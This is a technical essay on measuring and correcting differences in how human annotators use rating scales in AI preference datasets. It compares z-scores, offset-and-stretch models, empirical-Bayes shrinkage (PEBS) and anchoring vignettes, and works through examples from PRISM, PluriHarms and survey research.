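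Written definitions and worked examples should weaken the effect, because they give annotators something to compare with besides the current batch. Random assignment also helps, since large random batches resemble each other, but batches as small as HelpSteer's can differ a lot by chance. Batches also differ systematically when developers give some annotators code and others casual chat. HelpSteer3's two annotation vendors worked on different kinds of prompts, so range-frequency effects are one more possible reason their labels differed.

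The theory also affects how to interpret the falling share of "significantly better" labels in Llama 2's weekly batches, which Meta attributed to improving models. If annotators partly reset their standards to each new batch, the labels understate how much the differences in quality shrank. A margin of 3 would then correspond to a smaller real difference in a late batch than in an early one.

### Scoring the same response twice

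The best evidence on people who annotate AI responses comes from *Position*, in which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotation responses don't reflect genuine preferences. In PRISM, they looked for participants who had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. In 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale.

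In 44 of those cases the prompt, the response and the model were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored an accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache at 89 once and 15 another time.

Neither person's opinion of the reply is likely to have changed that much. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference and answered because the form required it. They attributed 14 to preferences that people made up on the spot, and only four to confusion or inattention. In one of the 14, the same participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. These classifications are judgments, though, since a careless participant and one with no preference could give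 the same pair of scores for a greeting.

Context is another possible explanation. PRISM participants scored several models' replies to the same opening message, so a plain greeting might score 100 next to a garbled reply and 10 next to three friendlier ones. Range-frequency theory would predict this kind of difference. One could test this explanation by checking whether a reply's score depended on the quality of the replies shown with it.

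The overall rate of inconsistency is harder to interpret. The 136 pairs are 20% of the 683, so in the other 80% the two scores were fairly close. But Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median participant gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs matched by prompt. The pool probably includes different responses to the same prompt, and it isn't inconsistent to score a good response 40 points above a bad one.

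Some of these changes might follow a pattern. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long or distressing work could change what annotators reward, so that labels partly record the annotator's state. They have a plan for testing this but no measurements yet. Suppose Ana's reward gap in favour of a gentle reply is 1 when she is rested, so she picks it 73% of the time, and 0 when she is worn out, so she picks it 50% of the time. If she gives half her labels in each state, the fitted gap is 0.47. More labels in the same proportions would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't move it closer to 1. Averaging over annotators wouldn't remove the shift either if they all worked under the same conditions.

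### Strict and lenient judges of harm

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Unlike in PRISM, nearly everyone rated the same prompts, so differences between people can't come from their rating different prompts.

For three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 71% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. The wording also changed the group's average rating from 79.6 to 64.7.

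They then measured each person's inconsistency by theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings picked at random. Ghafouri and colleagues split the annotators at the median ratio and found that the more consistent half gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average. They conclude that inconsistency isn't harmless noise, because the less consistent annotators also judged more permissively.

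The ratio doesn't measure scale use directly, because it divides each person's variance by their own. It also doesn't cleanly measure inconsistency. Suppose Ana and Ben agree exactly about how harmful four prompts are: 90 and 60 for two about weapons, 30 and 10 for two about privacy. Ana gives 100 to anything above 50, Ben gives 100 to anything above 80, and both give 0 to the rest.

| | Weapons prompts | Privacy prompts | Average rating | Average inconsistency ratio |
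|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Ben | 100, 0 | 0, 0 | 25 | 1 |

Ben's ratings look as inconsistent as random grouping, and more permissive than Ana's, although he applies his rule perfectly and agrees with her about every prompt. A difference in thresholds alone can therefore produce the pattern that Ghafouri and colleagues found. So could a real difference of opinion, if Ben thought the second weapons prompt was harmless. Carelessness is also a possible cause, because people who answer at random average about 50, which would lower their half's average if careful people mostly gave higher ratings.

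The right response depends on which of the three explanations is true. If the permissive annotators were careless, filtering them out improves the data. If they had different thresholds, adjusting for the difference would be better. If they disagreed about harm, filtering them out removes a point of view from the data.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, they drew five annotators at a time and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Using only the consistent half of annotators flipped 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms relative to using everyone, which is about 11% rather than 18.6%. Using only the inconsistent half flipped 11. Together the two counts make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which is close to the published figure but isn't the effect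 of filtering. Some verdicts near 50 would also flip if half the annotators were removed at random, so a comparison with random removal would show how much the inconsistency itself matters.

### Different grades and opposite choices

Annotators can disagree about how much better a response is or about which response is better. If Ana says "much better" and Ben says "slightly better" about the same response, different thresholds for using the stronger label could explain it. If Ben instead prefers the other response, thresholds can't explain the disagreement, because they affect only how strong a label someone uses once they lean one way. It must come from noise, a difference in what they value or a different reading of the task.

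*Diverging Preferences* examined disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted their causes into unclear prompts, response style, refusals and annotator error. Most disagreements came from things like unclear prompts and style, as when one person wants a long answer and another a short one. So a good deal of the disagreement about which response is better is real and shouldn't be treated as noise.

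Disagreement about which answer is better also makes real differences in preference strength more likely, because people who want different things from an answer often differ in how much they want them.

### Designs that separate the explanations

No single design rules out every rival explanation, but each of the following removes at least one.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
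|---|---|---|
| Everyone grades the same pairs | Differences that don't come from the items | Whether opinion, carelessness or scale use is the cause |
| Each annotator grades some pairs twice, without knowing it | How noisy each annotator is | Whether a steady difference is opinion or scale use |
| The same pair appears in randomly assigned batches | How much the other items change its label | How annotators differ when their batches match |
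| Random groups get different wording for the grades | How much the words alone change the labels | How much two annotators differ under the same wording |
| Each annotator answers many unrelated questions | Habits that don't depend on the subject | Whether extreme answers mean strong feelings |

Scale use and strength of feeling are the hardest pair to separate, because both can be steady and affect all of a person's labels. Questions with the same true answer for everyone, such as those Benjamin and colleagues use to calibrate survey responses, offer a more direct check on scale use.

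Repeating items is the cheapest way to start measuring how each annotator uses the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and using at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, five people rate 2,000 items each, and repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Preference datasets often give each annotator far fewer items. An annotator who grades 19 pairs, the average for HelpSteer3, would have to grade nearly all of them twice. Developers who want to know how individuals use the scale would do better to hire fewer people and give each more pairs, though they would then hear from a narrower range of people.

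## Estimating each annotator's scale from existing ratings

Developers usually can't add repeated items to data they have already collected. Several statistical methods instead estimate how each annotator uses the scale from the existing ratings. These methods require a record of who gave each rating, but no new ratings. Because ratings alone don't separate scale use from strength of feeling, every method relies on some assumption about people's true opinions. Wang and Shah note that corrections for miscalibrated reviewers usually rest on simplifying assumptions about the form of the miscalibration.

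### Subtracting the mean and dividing by the spread

The simplest method converts each rating into a z-score:

z = (rating − the annotator's mean rating) / the standard deviation of the annotator's ratings

A z-score of 1 means the rating is one standard deviation above that annotator's average. WMT, a yearly machine-translation conference, began standardizing its judges' 0-100 scores this way in 2017.

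Suppose Ana and Ben rate the same three replies to a grieving user on a 0-100 slider.

| Reply | Ana's rating | Ben's rating | Total rating | Ana's z-score | Ben's z-score | Total z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 90 | 40 | 130 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 60 | 50 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brisk | 30 | 60 | 90 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the two care equally but Ben prefers to stay near the middle of the slider, his 40 and 60 express what Ana would express with 30 and 90. The gentle and brisk replies should then tie. The raw ratings wrongly put the gentle reply 40 points ahead, and the z-scores correct this.

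The ratings in the table could also arise if Ana and Ben used the slider in exactly the same way, but Ana had just lost her father and Ben was rating replies to pass an afternoon. Her 60-point gap between the two replies would then reflect a preference three times as strong as Ben's, whose gap is 20. The gentle reply should win by 40 points, but using z-scores produces a tie.

Standardizing is right only if everyone's true opinions of the items they rated have the same average and spread. Whitfill and Slocum assume only the equal spread when they divide each person's numerical judgments by their standard deviation.

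Subtracting an annotator's mean can distort strength labels, because zero on a scale from −3 to 3 already means no preference. If Ana's labels are 3, 2 and 1, subtracting her mean of 2 gives 1, 0 and −1, which reverses her preference on the third pair. A developer should instead divide her labels by their typical size, which leaves zero unchanged.

### When annotators rate different items

*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) points out that z-scores can't distinguish a lenient annotator from one who received better translations unless the annotators rated some of the same items.

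Knowles gives an example in which a score of 50 gets three different z-scores, depending on the other scores in the batch. Its z-score is 0 if the others are 25, 50 and 75, 0.39 if they are 0, 25 and 75, and −0.39 if they are 25, 75 and 100. These differences could come from the annotators' habits, or from a batch that happened to include a deliberately damaged translation or an excellent human one.

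WMT organizers often included both kinds of item to check that annotators were paying attention, and the scores for these items counted towards each annotator's mean and standard deviation. In 2018, the share of annotators whose batches included a human reference translation ranged from 4.9% to 98.8%, depending on the language pair. In simulations based on WMT data, Knowles found that unusually good or bad systems could change how the other systems ranked. One of WMT's annotation tools also recorded an identifier for each batch instead of each annotator, so WMT standardized scores by batch when it meant to standardize them by annotator.

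Small samples add random error. With 19 ratings, the number of pairs per annotator in HelpSteer3, an estimate of a person's standard deviation will typically be off by about a sixth, and an estimate of their mean by nearly a quarter of a standard deviation. This holds even if their habits never change and their ratings follow a bell curve.

### Does standardizing make results more repeatable?

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested standardization on nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. The translators marked errors in machine translations as minor or major, and a formula turned the marks into scores. Some translators were much harsher than others, and one might mark an error as major that another would mark as minor.

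Three translators scored every item, so Riley and colleagues could simulate many smaller studies by drawing different subsets of the ratings. They compared the studies two at a time and counted a pair as stable if every significant difference between systems in one study had the same direction in the other.

Z-scores gave the most stable rankings, though often by a small margin. They helped much more when a few translators had done most of the work, or when each translator had scored an uneven mix of systems. For English to German, having the same translator score all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled stability compared with assigning them freely. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only "weakly" because the largest gains occur in studies that don't follow their other advice.

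They also tried giving more weight to translators who marked more errors, reasoning that experts rarely report errors that aren't there but often miss real ones. Z-scoring instead scales down the same translators' scores, as if those translators were harsh. We can't tell from the scores alone which treatment is right, but weighting by error count improved stability less consistently.

A stable ranking is also not necessarily accurate. Ranking the systems alphabetically, for example, would give the same order whatever the ratings were. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that reducing the variance of a ranking could move it away from the true one.

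### A personal offset and stretch

Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, built a fuller model of survey answers. Each person has an offset and a stretch, as in Raj's formula for the PRISM scores, but the model also covers the step from a feeling to one of a few fixed grades:

felt answer = average answer to this question + offset + stretch × personal opinion

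The person then reports whichever grade covers their felt answer. This matters most at the ends of the scale. If two of a customer's felt answers are 10.4 and 13 on a scale that stops at 10, they report 10 for both. A z-score treats the two answers as equal, whereas the model treats each 10 as somewhere above the last cutoff and uses the customer's other answers to estimate how far above.

The model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates each person's parameters together with the distribution of those parameters across people. McCulloch and Rossi give the details in *rscaleUsage*, their software for fitting it. Everyone has the same cutoffs between grades, though the grades need not be equally wide. Everyone's opinions come from the same bell-shaped distribution, with one set of averages and correlations between questions. Offsets and stretches come from another distribution.

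The model relies mainly on the shared distribution of opinions to estimate each person's scale. Under that distribution, one person is very unlikely to hold extreme opinions about nearly everything, so the model assigns a large stretch to a customer who answers 1 or 10 to nearly every question. McCulloch and Rossi warn against using the software when each person has answered only a few questions, because the pattern of a person's answers is the only evidence about their scale use.

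*Analyzing Marketing Data with an R-based Bayesian Approach* (Rossi, 2006) applies the model to a survey in which 1,810 business customers rated an advertising product on ten questions, from 1 (poor) to 10 (excellent). The correlations between questions depend heavily on the correction.

| Pair of questions | Raw ratings | Z-scores for each person | Offset and stretch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall value and a question about price | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
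| Two questions about price | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Two questions about effectiveness | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Overall value and a question about effectiveness | 0.45 | −0.21 | −0.12 |

Raw ratings exaggerate the correlations, because people who favour high numbers give them to every question. The z-scores overcorrect. Each person's ten z-scores must add up to zero, so a high score on one question forces lower scores on others. Even if the ten questions were unrelated, this would produce an average correlation of about −0.11. For the same reason, a customer who is pleased with everything gets the same z-scores as one who is equally displeased with everything.

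Rossi checked the correction against the survey's questions about past spending and planned increases. He ranked customers by overall satisfaction, using first the model's corrected answers and then the raw ones, and compared the change in spending among the top-ranked customers with the average change. The top 5% had 3.59 times the average change when ranked by corrected answers, but only 0.69 times when ranked by raw answers, which is worse than picking customers at random. The difference was smaller for the top half, at 1.62 times the average for corrected answers and 1.29 for raw. The top 5% is only about 90 customers, so the 3.59 is probably imprecise, but the corrected answers did better at every cutoff.

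This is useful evidence that the model separates satisfaction from habit, at least for customers. But preference datasets usually have no equivalent of spending to check the model's estimates against. The assumption about opinions is also harder to defend for annotators whose own preferences are supposed to count. If Ana really feels more strongly than other people about most of what she reads, the model will attribute much of that to her stretch.

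### Personal thresholds

Describing an annotator who uses "better" like everyone else but almost never says "much better" requires a separate threshold for each grade, because an offset moves all of a person's thresholds together and a stretch moves them apart in proportion.

Suppose Ana and Ben each grade 100 pairs, assigned at random.

| | Slightly better | Better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|
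| Ana | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Ben | 60 | 30 | 10 |

If the differences that Ana and Ben each feel are spread evenly between 0 and 10, Ana's thresholds must be at 3 and 6, and Ben's at 6 and 9. We can then replace each label with the midpoint of its range, so "better" becomes 4.5 from Ana and 7.5 from Ben.

But suppose Ben's thresholds are also at 3 and 6, and he feels small differences more often than Ana does. His row of the table would be the same, and his "better" should count as 4.5. Random assignment makes the two batches similar in quality, but it doesn't make Ana and Ben feel equally strongly about them.

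We could instead assume that people agree about each item. Rasch models, developed for scoring tests, do this by giving each item one position on a scale and each rater a severity. *Rating the Raters* uses one for hate speech. The log-odds of a rater choosing one grade over the one below depend on how hateful the comment is, how readily people agree with the question, the rater's severity and a threshold for that grade. Severity shifts all the thresholds together, so ratings from two raters with different severities can still give the same estimate of how hateful a comment is.

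*Rating the Raters* (2026) first fitted this scale to human ratings and then placed language models on it. All the models had lower severities than the median person, which here means they flagged comments more readily. Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to flag less readily (correlation 0.52). Developers who mix human and AI annotators could use the scale to see how much the two differ in severity. But the statistical model assumes that each comment has one true level of hatefulness. If members of a targeted group recognise a slur that others miss, their ratings look like low severity, and adjusting for it would discount what they know.

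If a model lets thresholds vary freely from person to person, it needs a further restriction before the data can determine its parameters. Henninger's dissertation on response styles develops one such model, which uses a theoretically motivated restriction and makes few assumptions about what the styles look like. Henninger recommends it for research in which response styles differ between groups, and illustrates it with personality questionnaires from several countries.

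Some statisticians tie scale use to people's characteristics instead of estimating it for each person. *Response Styles in Rating Scales* describes a model in which response style depends only on such characteristics, which avoids assumptions about unobserved personal traits. This approach is unlikely to work well for annotators. When Raj tested six characteristics of PRISM participants, including age, education and political orientation, only gender was reliably related to their offsets or stretches, and it explained 1.8% of the variation in offsets.

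### How PEBS fits a line for each rater

Raj's method is called per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage (PEBS). Shrinkage is an old statistical technique that pulls an uncertain estimate towards the average, and pulls it further when there is less data. PEBS has four steps.

1. Train one reward model on everyone's preferences. For PRISM, Raj used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, which picked the preferred response 64% of the time for people it had not trained on.
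2. For each rater, fit a straight line that predicts their scores from the model's rewards. The slope of the line is the rater's stretch, and its height is their offset.
3. Estimate how much the true slopes and offsets vary between raters. This is the variance of the fitted values minus the part that comes from having few ratings per person.
4. Move each rater's slope and offset towards the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

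weight = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance between raters from step 3, unrelated to the noise scale τ of the choice model, and V is the uncertainty of this rater's own estimate. If raters differ a lot and this rater has many ratings, the weight is close to 1 and the estimate stays close to the rater's own line. With few ratings, V is large and the weight falls towards 0.

Suppose Ana has scored six responses. The reward model assigns a reward of −1 to three of them and 1 to the other three. Her scores average 70 for the first group and 90 for the second, so her line has an offset of 80 and a slope of 10. Say the population's line has an offset of 60 and a slope of 6.

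Raj estimates that on PRISM, raters' offsets have a variance of 115.7 and their slopes a variance of 26.2, and that individual scores scatter around each rater's line with a standard deviation of 23.5. With six ratings, and rewards that vary by 1 in either direction, V is 23.5² / 6 = 92 for both the offset and the slope.

| | Ana's own estimate | Population | Weight on Ana's estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
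| Offset | 80 | 60 | 115.7 / (115.7 + 92) = 0.56 | 71.1 |
| Slope | 10 | 6 | 26.2 / (26.2 + 92) = 0.22 | 6.9 |

For a new response with a reward of 1, PEBS predicts that Ana will score it 71.1 + 6.9 = 78. Her own line would give 90, and the population's line would give 66. If she had scored 60 responses with the same averages, V would be 9.2, the weights would rise to 0.93 and 0.74, and the prediction would be 87.5.

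The weights depend on estimates of τ², which could be wrong. Raj simulated the method with PRISM's numbers and found that estimating τ² instead of knowing it added only about 0.2% to the average squared error in the slopes.

### What PEBS improved

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants by holding out a fifth of each person's scores at a time and predicting them from the rest. The table gives the root-mean-square error in points on the 0-100 scale.

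| Method | Typical error | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards with no calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

The 8.58% improvement (95% interval 7.59% to 9.42%) is about 2.2 points, but predictions for a typical response are still off by more than 20 points. Fitting a separate line for each person without shrinkage achieves most of the gain once people have enough ratings.

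Most of this gain also comes from the offsets. Shrinking only the offsets reduces the error by 7.46%, and shrinking only the slopes reduces it by 0.74%. The gain from offsets appears even when the rewards are shuffled and carry no information, because much of it comes from knowing that some people give higher scores than others.

This limits what PEBS can do for reward gaps, because the offset cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Whether Ana's gap of 20 points means the same as Ben's depends only on the slope.

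Accuracy at picking the better of two responses is 68.34% both with one line for everyone and with PEBS, because a line with a positive slope never changes which of two responses is higher. One of the 1,394 raters ended up with a slightly negative slope. Raj also reports that the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs fell by 5.7%. The median pair hardly changed, though, and he attributes the gain to a minority of raters with unusual offsets. His explanation is puzzling, because the offset cancels when both responses in a pair have the same rater.

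Stricter tests gave smaller gains. The error fell by 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's latest scores from their earlier ones, and by 5.88% when he held out whole conversations. Scores in one conversation share a topic and a mood, so part of the 8.58% reduction may reflect the conversation rather than lasting habits. P-GenRM, a rival method that groups users into learned types, reduced the error by 8.13% in the test with whole conversations.

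PEBS reduced the error by 9.66% on the PluriHarms harm ratings, but by only 1.21% on a dataset of ratings by OpenAssistant volunteers. On PluriHarms, adjusting only offsets or only slopes made predictions worse.

So far, PEBS has little to offer for strength labels like "slightly better". Its most relevant failure is on MultiPref's graded comparisons, where the gain was only 0.47%. Raj's formula, which uses a small pilot to forecast the gain, had predicted 17.96%, although it was accurate to within 0.2 percentage points on four datasets. Raj attributes the error to the method's assumption that variation is bell-shaped, which doesn't hold for a handful of ordered grades, and he suggests replacing that part of the model.

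Its performance also depends on the reward model. In a separate test on HelpSteer2, Raj treated the five quality scores for each response as if they came from five raters. The error in predicting coherence scores fell by 42% with a Phi-3 base model but rose by 171% with Llama-3-8B, apparently because the trained Llama model gave nearly the same prediction to every response. Although this test did not measure differences between people, a line fitted to a nearly constant reward would be just as unreliable for a real rater.

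### Who loses from shrinkage

PEBS made predictions worse for 392 of the 1,394 PRISM participants, or 28.1%. Some losses are unavoidable because shrinkage treats someone with an unusual average and few ratings as probably closer to normal than they look. That assumption is reasonable overall but wrong for people who really are unusual. With the weights in Ana's example, shrinkage moves the offset of someone with six ratings 44% of the way to the population's average.

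Raj points out that people with few ratings may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups. If so, the method would erase more of those groups' scale use than other people's. He recommends checking the effect on minority raters when unusual ratings matter to a decision.

With about three ratings per person, PEBS did worse on average than a single population line. Raj advises using the population line until a rater has at least five ratings. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings per person to match the population line. In theory, shrinkage with the right variances should never do worse on average than the population line, so the loss at three ratings suggests that the variances or the model's other assumptions are inaccurate when data is so scarce.

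### Predicting scores or comparing people

PEBS estimates the rating Ana would give a response. Adding her rewards to Ben's also requires knowing how much the response matters to her, in units that apply to both of them.

Suppose Ana's slope is 10 and Ben's is 5. If two responses differ in reward by 2, PEBS predicts that Ana will score them 20 points apart and Ben 10 points apart. If we divide each gap by the rater's slope to put their scores on a common scale, we get 2 for both, but only because the shared reward model had already assigned both raters a gap of 2. Any difference that remains between Ana's and Ben's scores after this division counts as noise.

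We could also leave the slopes in and treat Ana's gap as twice the size of Ben's. That is right if she cares twice as much, but she may just move the slider further. Raj calls the slope and offset calibration, separate from disagreement about content, but he attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in values between raters. If he is right about the values, correcting for the slopes would remove some of what a developer wants to learn.

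His evidence is a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6 for the slopes, which compares the variation between raters with the noise in a single rater's scores. A high ratio is good evidence that the slopes differ reliably between people, but not that they reflect values rather than scale use, since a person's habits with a slider can be as steady as their values.

The slope also depends on whether a rater agrees with the shared reward model. Suppose Carla scores eight replies, four with a reward of 1 and four with a reward of −1. In each group she gives 100 to the two brisk replies and 0 to the two gentle ones. Her average is 50 in both groups, so her slope is zero. A rater who gave every reply 50 would get the same line, although Carla uses the whole slider and has very strong preferences.

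All of these PEBS results come from a single-author paper at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Raj planned several of the tests in advance and reports the failures in detail, which counts in the paper's favour, but workshops usually review papers more lightly than the main conference does. One of the larger claims also needs a better comparison. Raj relabelled preference pairs using corrected rewards and trained new language models on them, and accuracy on held-out users rose by 8.81 percentage points with Llama and 12.90 with Mistral. The correction almost never changes which response has the higher reward, so uncorrected rewards would have given nearly the same labels. Training models on those labels as well would show how much of the gain, if any, came from modelling each person's scale.

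## Calibrating annotators on shared reference items

Survey researchers can replace some of the assumptions behind these statistical corrections with data by asking everyone to judge a few extra cases, called calibration items, whose true answer should be the same for every respondent. If Ana and Ben answer a calibration item differently, the difference should come from how they use the scale or from error, not from their preferences.

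### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote Amartya Sen's example of how badly self-reports can mislead. Kerala has the highest life expectancy of any Indian state but the most reported illness, while Bihar, which has very poor medical services, has the least reported illness.

King and colleagues ask each respondent a question about themselves, and then the same question about several invented people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. One question is how much say the person has in getting the government to act on issues that interest them, with five possible answers from "no say at all" (1) to "unlimited say" (5). The people in the vignettes all lack clean drinking water but differ in what they can do about it. For example, Alison supports an opposition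 candidate who looks set to win, while Moses can't vote and suffers in silence.

Suppose Ana and Ben both answer "some say" (3) about themselves, and then rate the vignettes like this:

| Person in the vignette | Ana's answer | Ben's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alison, whose candidate will probably win | 5 | 3 |
| Imelda, who is collecting signatures for a petition | 4 | 2 |
| Jane, whose preferred party is certain to lose | 2 | 2 |
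| Toshiro, whose local leaders put industry first | 2 | 1 |
| Moses, who can't vote | 1 | 1 |

Ana's rating of herself, a 3, falls between her ratings of Imelda and Jane. Ben's rating of himself, also a 3, equals his rating of Alison. So Ben has more say than Ana, although both chose "some say". The researcher only needs to know where each person's self-rating falls among their ratings of the five vignettes, not what "some say" means to them.

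The position is a rank. It shows that Ben is ahead of Ana but not by how much, because the method does not fix the distance from Jane to Imelda or from Imelda to Alison. Adding up rewards would require those distances.

King and colleagues provide a statistical model that saves on survey costs by requiring vignette ratings from only some respondents. *Comparability of self rated health* (Salomon, Tandon and Murray, 2004) reports a six-country health survey that collected self-ratings from 3,012 people but vignette ratings from only 406 of them.

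### Two assumptions and Deaton's objection

The method depends on two assumptions. The first, response consistency, is that each person uses the answer options in the same way for themselves and for the people in the vignettes. It fails if people who feel inferior to the characters demand more of themselves before they claim "a lot of say". The second, vignette equivalence, is that everyone sees the same level of the measured quality in each vignette, apart from random error. It fails if some respondents think of influence through elections and others of influence through personal connections.

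The economist Angus Deaton raised serious doubts about vignette equivalence in 2011. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports his argument that a vignette leaves most of a person's life unstated, and respondents may fill in the rest from their own. They may also differ in empathy, or be unable to imagine a situation far from theirs. Someone with a comfortable life might assume, without noticing, that the person described has savings and helpful relatives. Respondents would then be rating different people, and their ratings would differ partly because of their own circumstances, which the survey is trying to measure.

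Deaton also pointed out a way to test the method. If someone's situation is the same as the one in a vignette, they should give themselves the same rating they give the character.

The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that studies wellbeing, says that studies of vignettes and similar methods generally find that comparability is imperfect, but that the biases are typically too small to reverse the sign of an effect. It also says researchers lack evidence on whether methods with different assumptions give the same results. Its own pilot survey of 128 people was too small to settle this.

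### Rating circles as well as stories

Benjamin and colleagues reduce the dependence on vignettes by adding visual calibration items. They ask respondents how dark a circle is, how curvy a line is, and how large a region of an invented continent is, on a slider from 0 ("lowest level possible") to 100 ("highest level possible"). These questions have no good or bad answers, and respondents have no life story to project onto them. The nine visual items and nine vignettes come in groups of three, each with a low, a middle and a high level.

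Between June and December 2022, 5,970 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk completed the survey. The main analysis uses the 3,358 who answered the demographic questions and passed strict quality checks. They also rated 33 aspects of their own wellbeing on the same slider.

The model gives each person an offset and a stretch:

answer = 60 + offset + stretch × (common answer − 60) + error

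The common answer is the average answer the whole sample would give for the same thing. The 60 comes from the data and is the point on the slider around which people's scales seem to stretch and shrink. Benjamin and colleagues estimate a person's stretch by plotting that person's 18 answers against the sample's average answers and taking the slope of a line through them.

Suppose Ana and Ben rate three circles.

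| Circle | Sample average | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| Medium | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Dark | 70 | 80 | 60 |

Ana's stretch is 1.5 and Ben's is 0.5. In the earlier example of replies to a grieving user, Ana rated the gentle reply 90 and the brisk one 30, while Ben rated them 40 and 60. Dividing their gaps of 60 and 20 by their stretches gives 40 points each, so the replies tie. If Ana and Ben had rated the circles identically, their gaps would stay at 60 and 20, and Ana's preference would count three times as much as Ben's. Z-scores would produce a tie in both cases.

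Comparing an annotator's ratings of circles and replies also addresses the worry that people who give extreme ratings may just have strong feelings. Someone who gives extreme ratings to both probably tends to use the ends of the slider, while someone who does so only for replies probably has strong feelings about them.

### How large and how lasting the differences are

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that 95% of people have stretches between 0.4 and 1.6. For the same 20-point difference, a person at the lower limit would report 8 points and a person at the upper limit would report 32. Offsets have a standard deviation of about 8 points.

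Some of the variation in how people use a rating scale comes from general habit, and some depends on the subject. In a follow-up survey, 701 people answered 388 calibration items on 60 subjects, and general habit accounted for about three fifths of the variation in scale use. The share rose to about three quarters among vignettes about people's own lives. This could be because people treat similar subjects similarly, or because they project the same circumstances into every vignette.

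Stretches are also fairly stable over time. Of the first survey's respondents, 2,472 answered the same 18 items again, typically after about seven weeks. About 89% of the variance in stretches persisted, compared with 55% for offsets. This is encouraging for preference data, because the less stable offsets cancel in comparisons.

The evidence that people's habits in rating circles carry over to other questions is weaker. The spread of a person's answers about circles, lines and regions correlated at only 0.12 with the spread of their answers about their own wellbeing, compared with 0.46 for the vignettes. Either the vignettes are closer in subject to the wellbeing questions, or Deaton is right that people's own lives affect their vignette ratings. Telling respondents to rate "situations in other people's lives", instead of imagining themselves in the vignette, hardly changed the correlations,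 so instructions don't seem to solve the problem.

The adjustment has its largest effect on measured inequality in wellbeing. Correcting for scale use and response error cuts the variance of each of the four main wellbeing questions by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction comes from response error and one fifth from scale use (offsets and stretches), so scale use accounts for a little over a tenth of the original variance. The size of the error correction is uncertain because it assumes that people answer wellbeing questions as noisily as calibration items. A correction based on repeated answers removed only about half as much variance.

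Benjamin and colleagues tested their method on quantities that can be physically measured. Respondents rated their own height on the slider and also reported it in feet and inches. With both measures standardized, a one-unit increase in actual height was associated with a 0.49-unit increase in rated height before adjustment and a 0.85-unit increase after it, where 1 would be a perfect match. For weight, the figure rose from 0.40 to 0.91. Part of the gain is mechanical, because the adjusted version divides by a standard deviation that excludes response error and is therefore smaller. Halving the variance would by itself raise 0.49 to 0.69.

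In The Unjournal's interim evaluation from November 2025, *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2025), reviewers Caspar Kaiser and Alberto Prati each gave the paper an overall rating of 95. Kaiser called it a major methodological innovation but, according to The Unjournal, wanted more diverse and reliable samples. They reviewed a working paper that was still due to be revised.

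### Reference examples and qualification tests

Developers of preference datasets more often use shared items to train annotators than to measure differences between them. NVIDIA gives annotators sample pairs already labeled "slightly better", "better" and "much better", whereas with vignettes the annotators supply the labels themselves. Annotators adjust their thresholds to match the samples, so the developers don't need to estimate those thresholds afterwards or record who gave which label.

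Borderline examples align annotators' thresholds better than typical ones, though typical ones are easier to write. Suppose the example for "better" has a difference in quality of 4 and the example for "much better" has a difference of 8. Ana could put her threshold for "much better" at 4.5 and Ben could put his at 7.5, and both would label the examples correctly but disagree about every pair with a difference between 4.5 and 7.5. Now suppose the examples are closer to the intended boundary, with one at 5.5 labeled "better" and one at 6.5 labeled "much better". To label both correctly, Ana and Ben would need thresholds between 5.5 and 6.5.

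In a qualification test, candidates label reference pairs, and the developer hires those whose labels match the answer key. If differences in how annotators stretch the strength scale are as persistent as those on Benjamin and colleagues' slider, a test at hiring would still be informative weeks later. But a candidate who misuses "much better" would get the same failing mark as one who disagrees with the key about which response is better.

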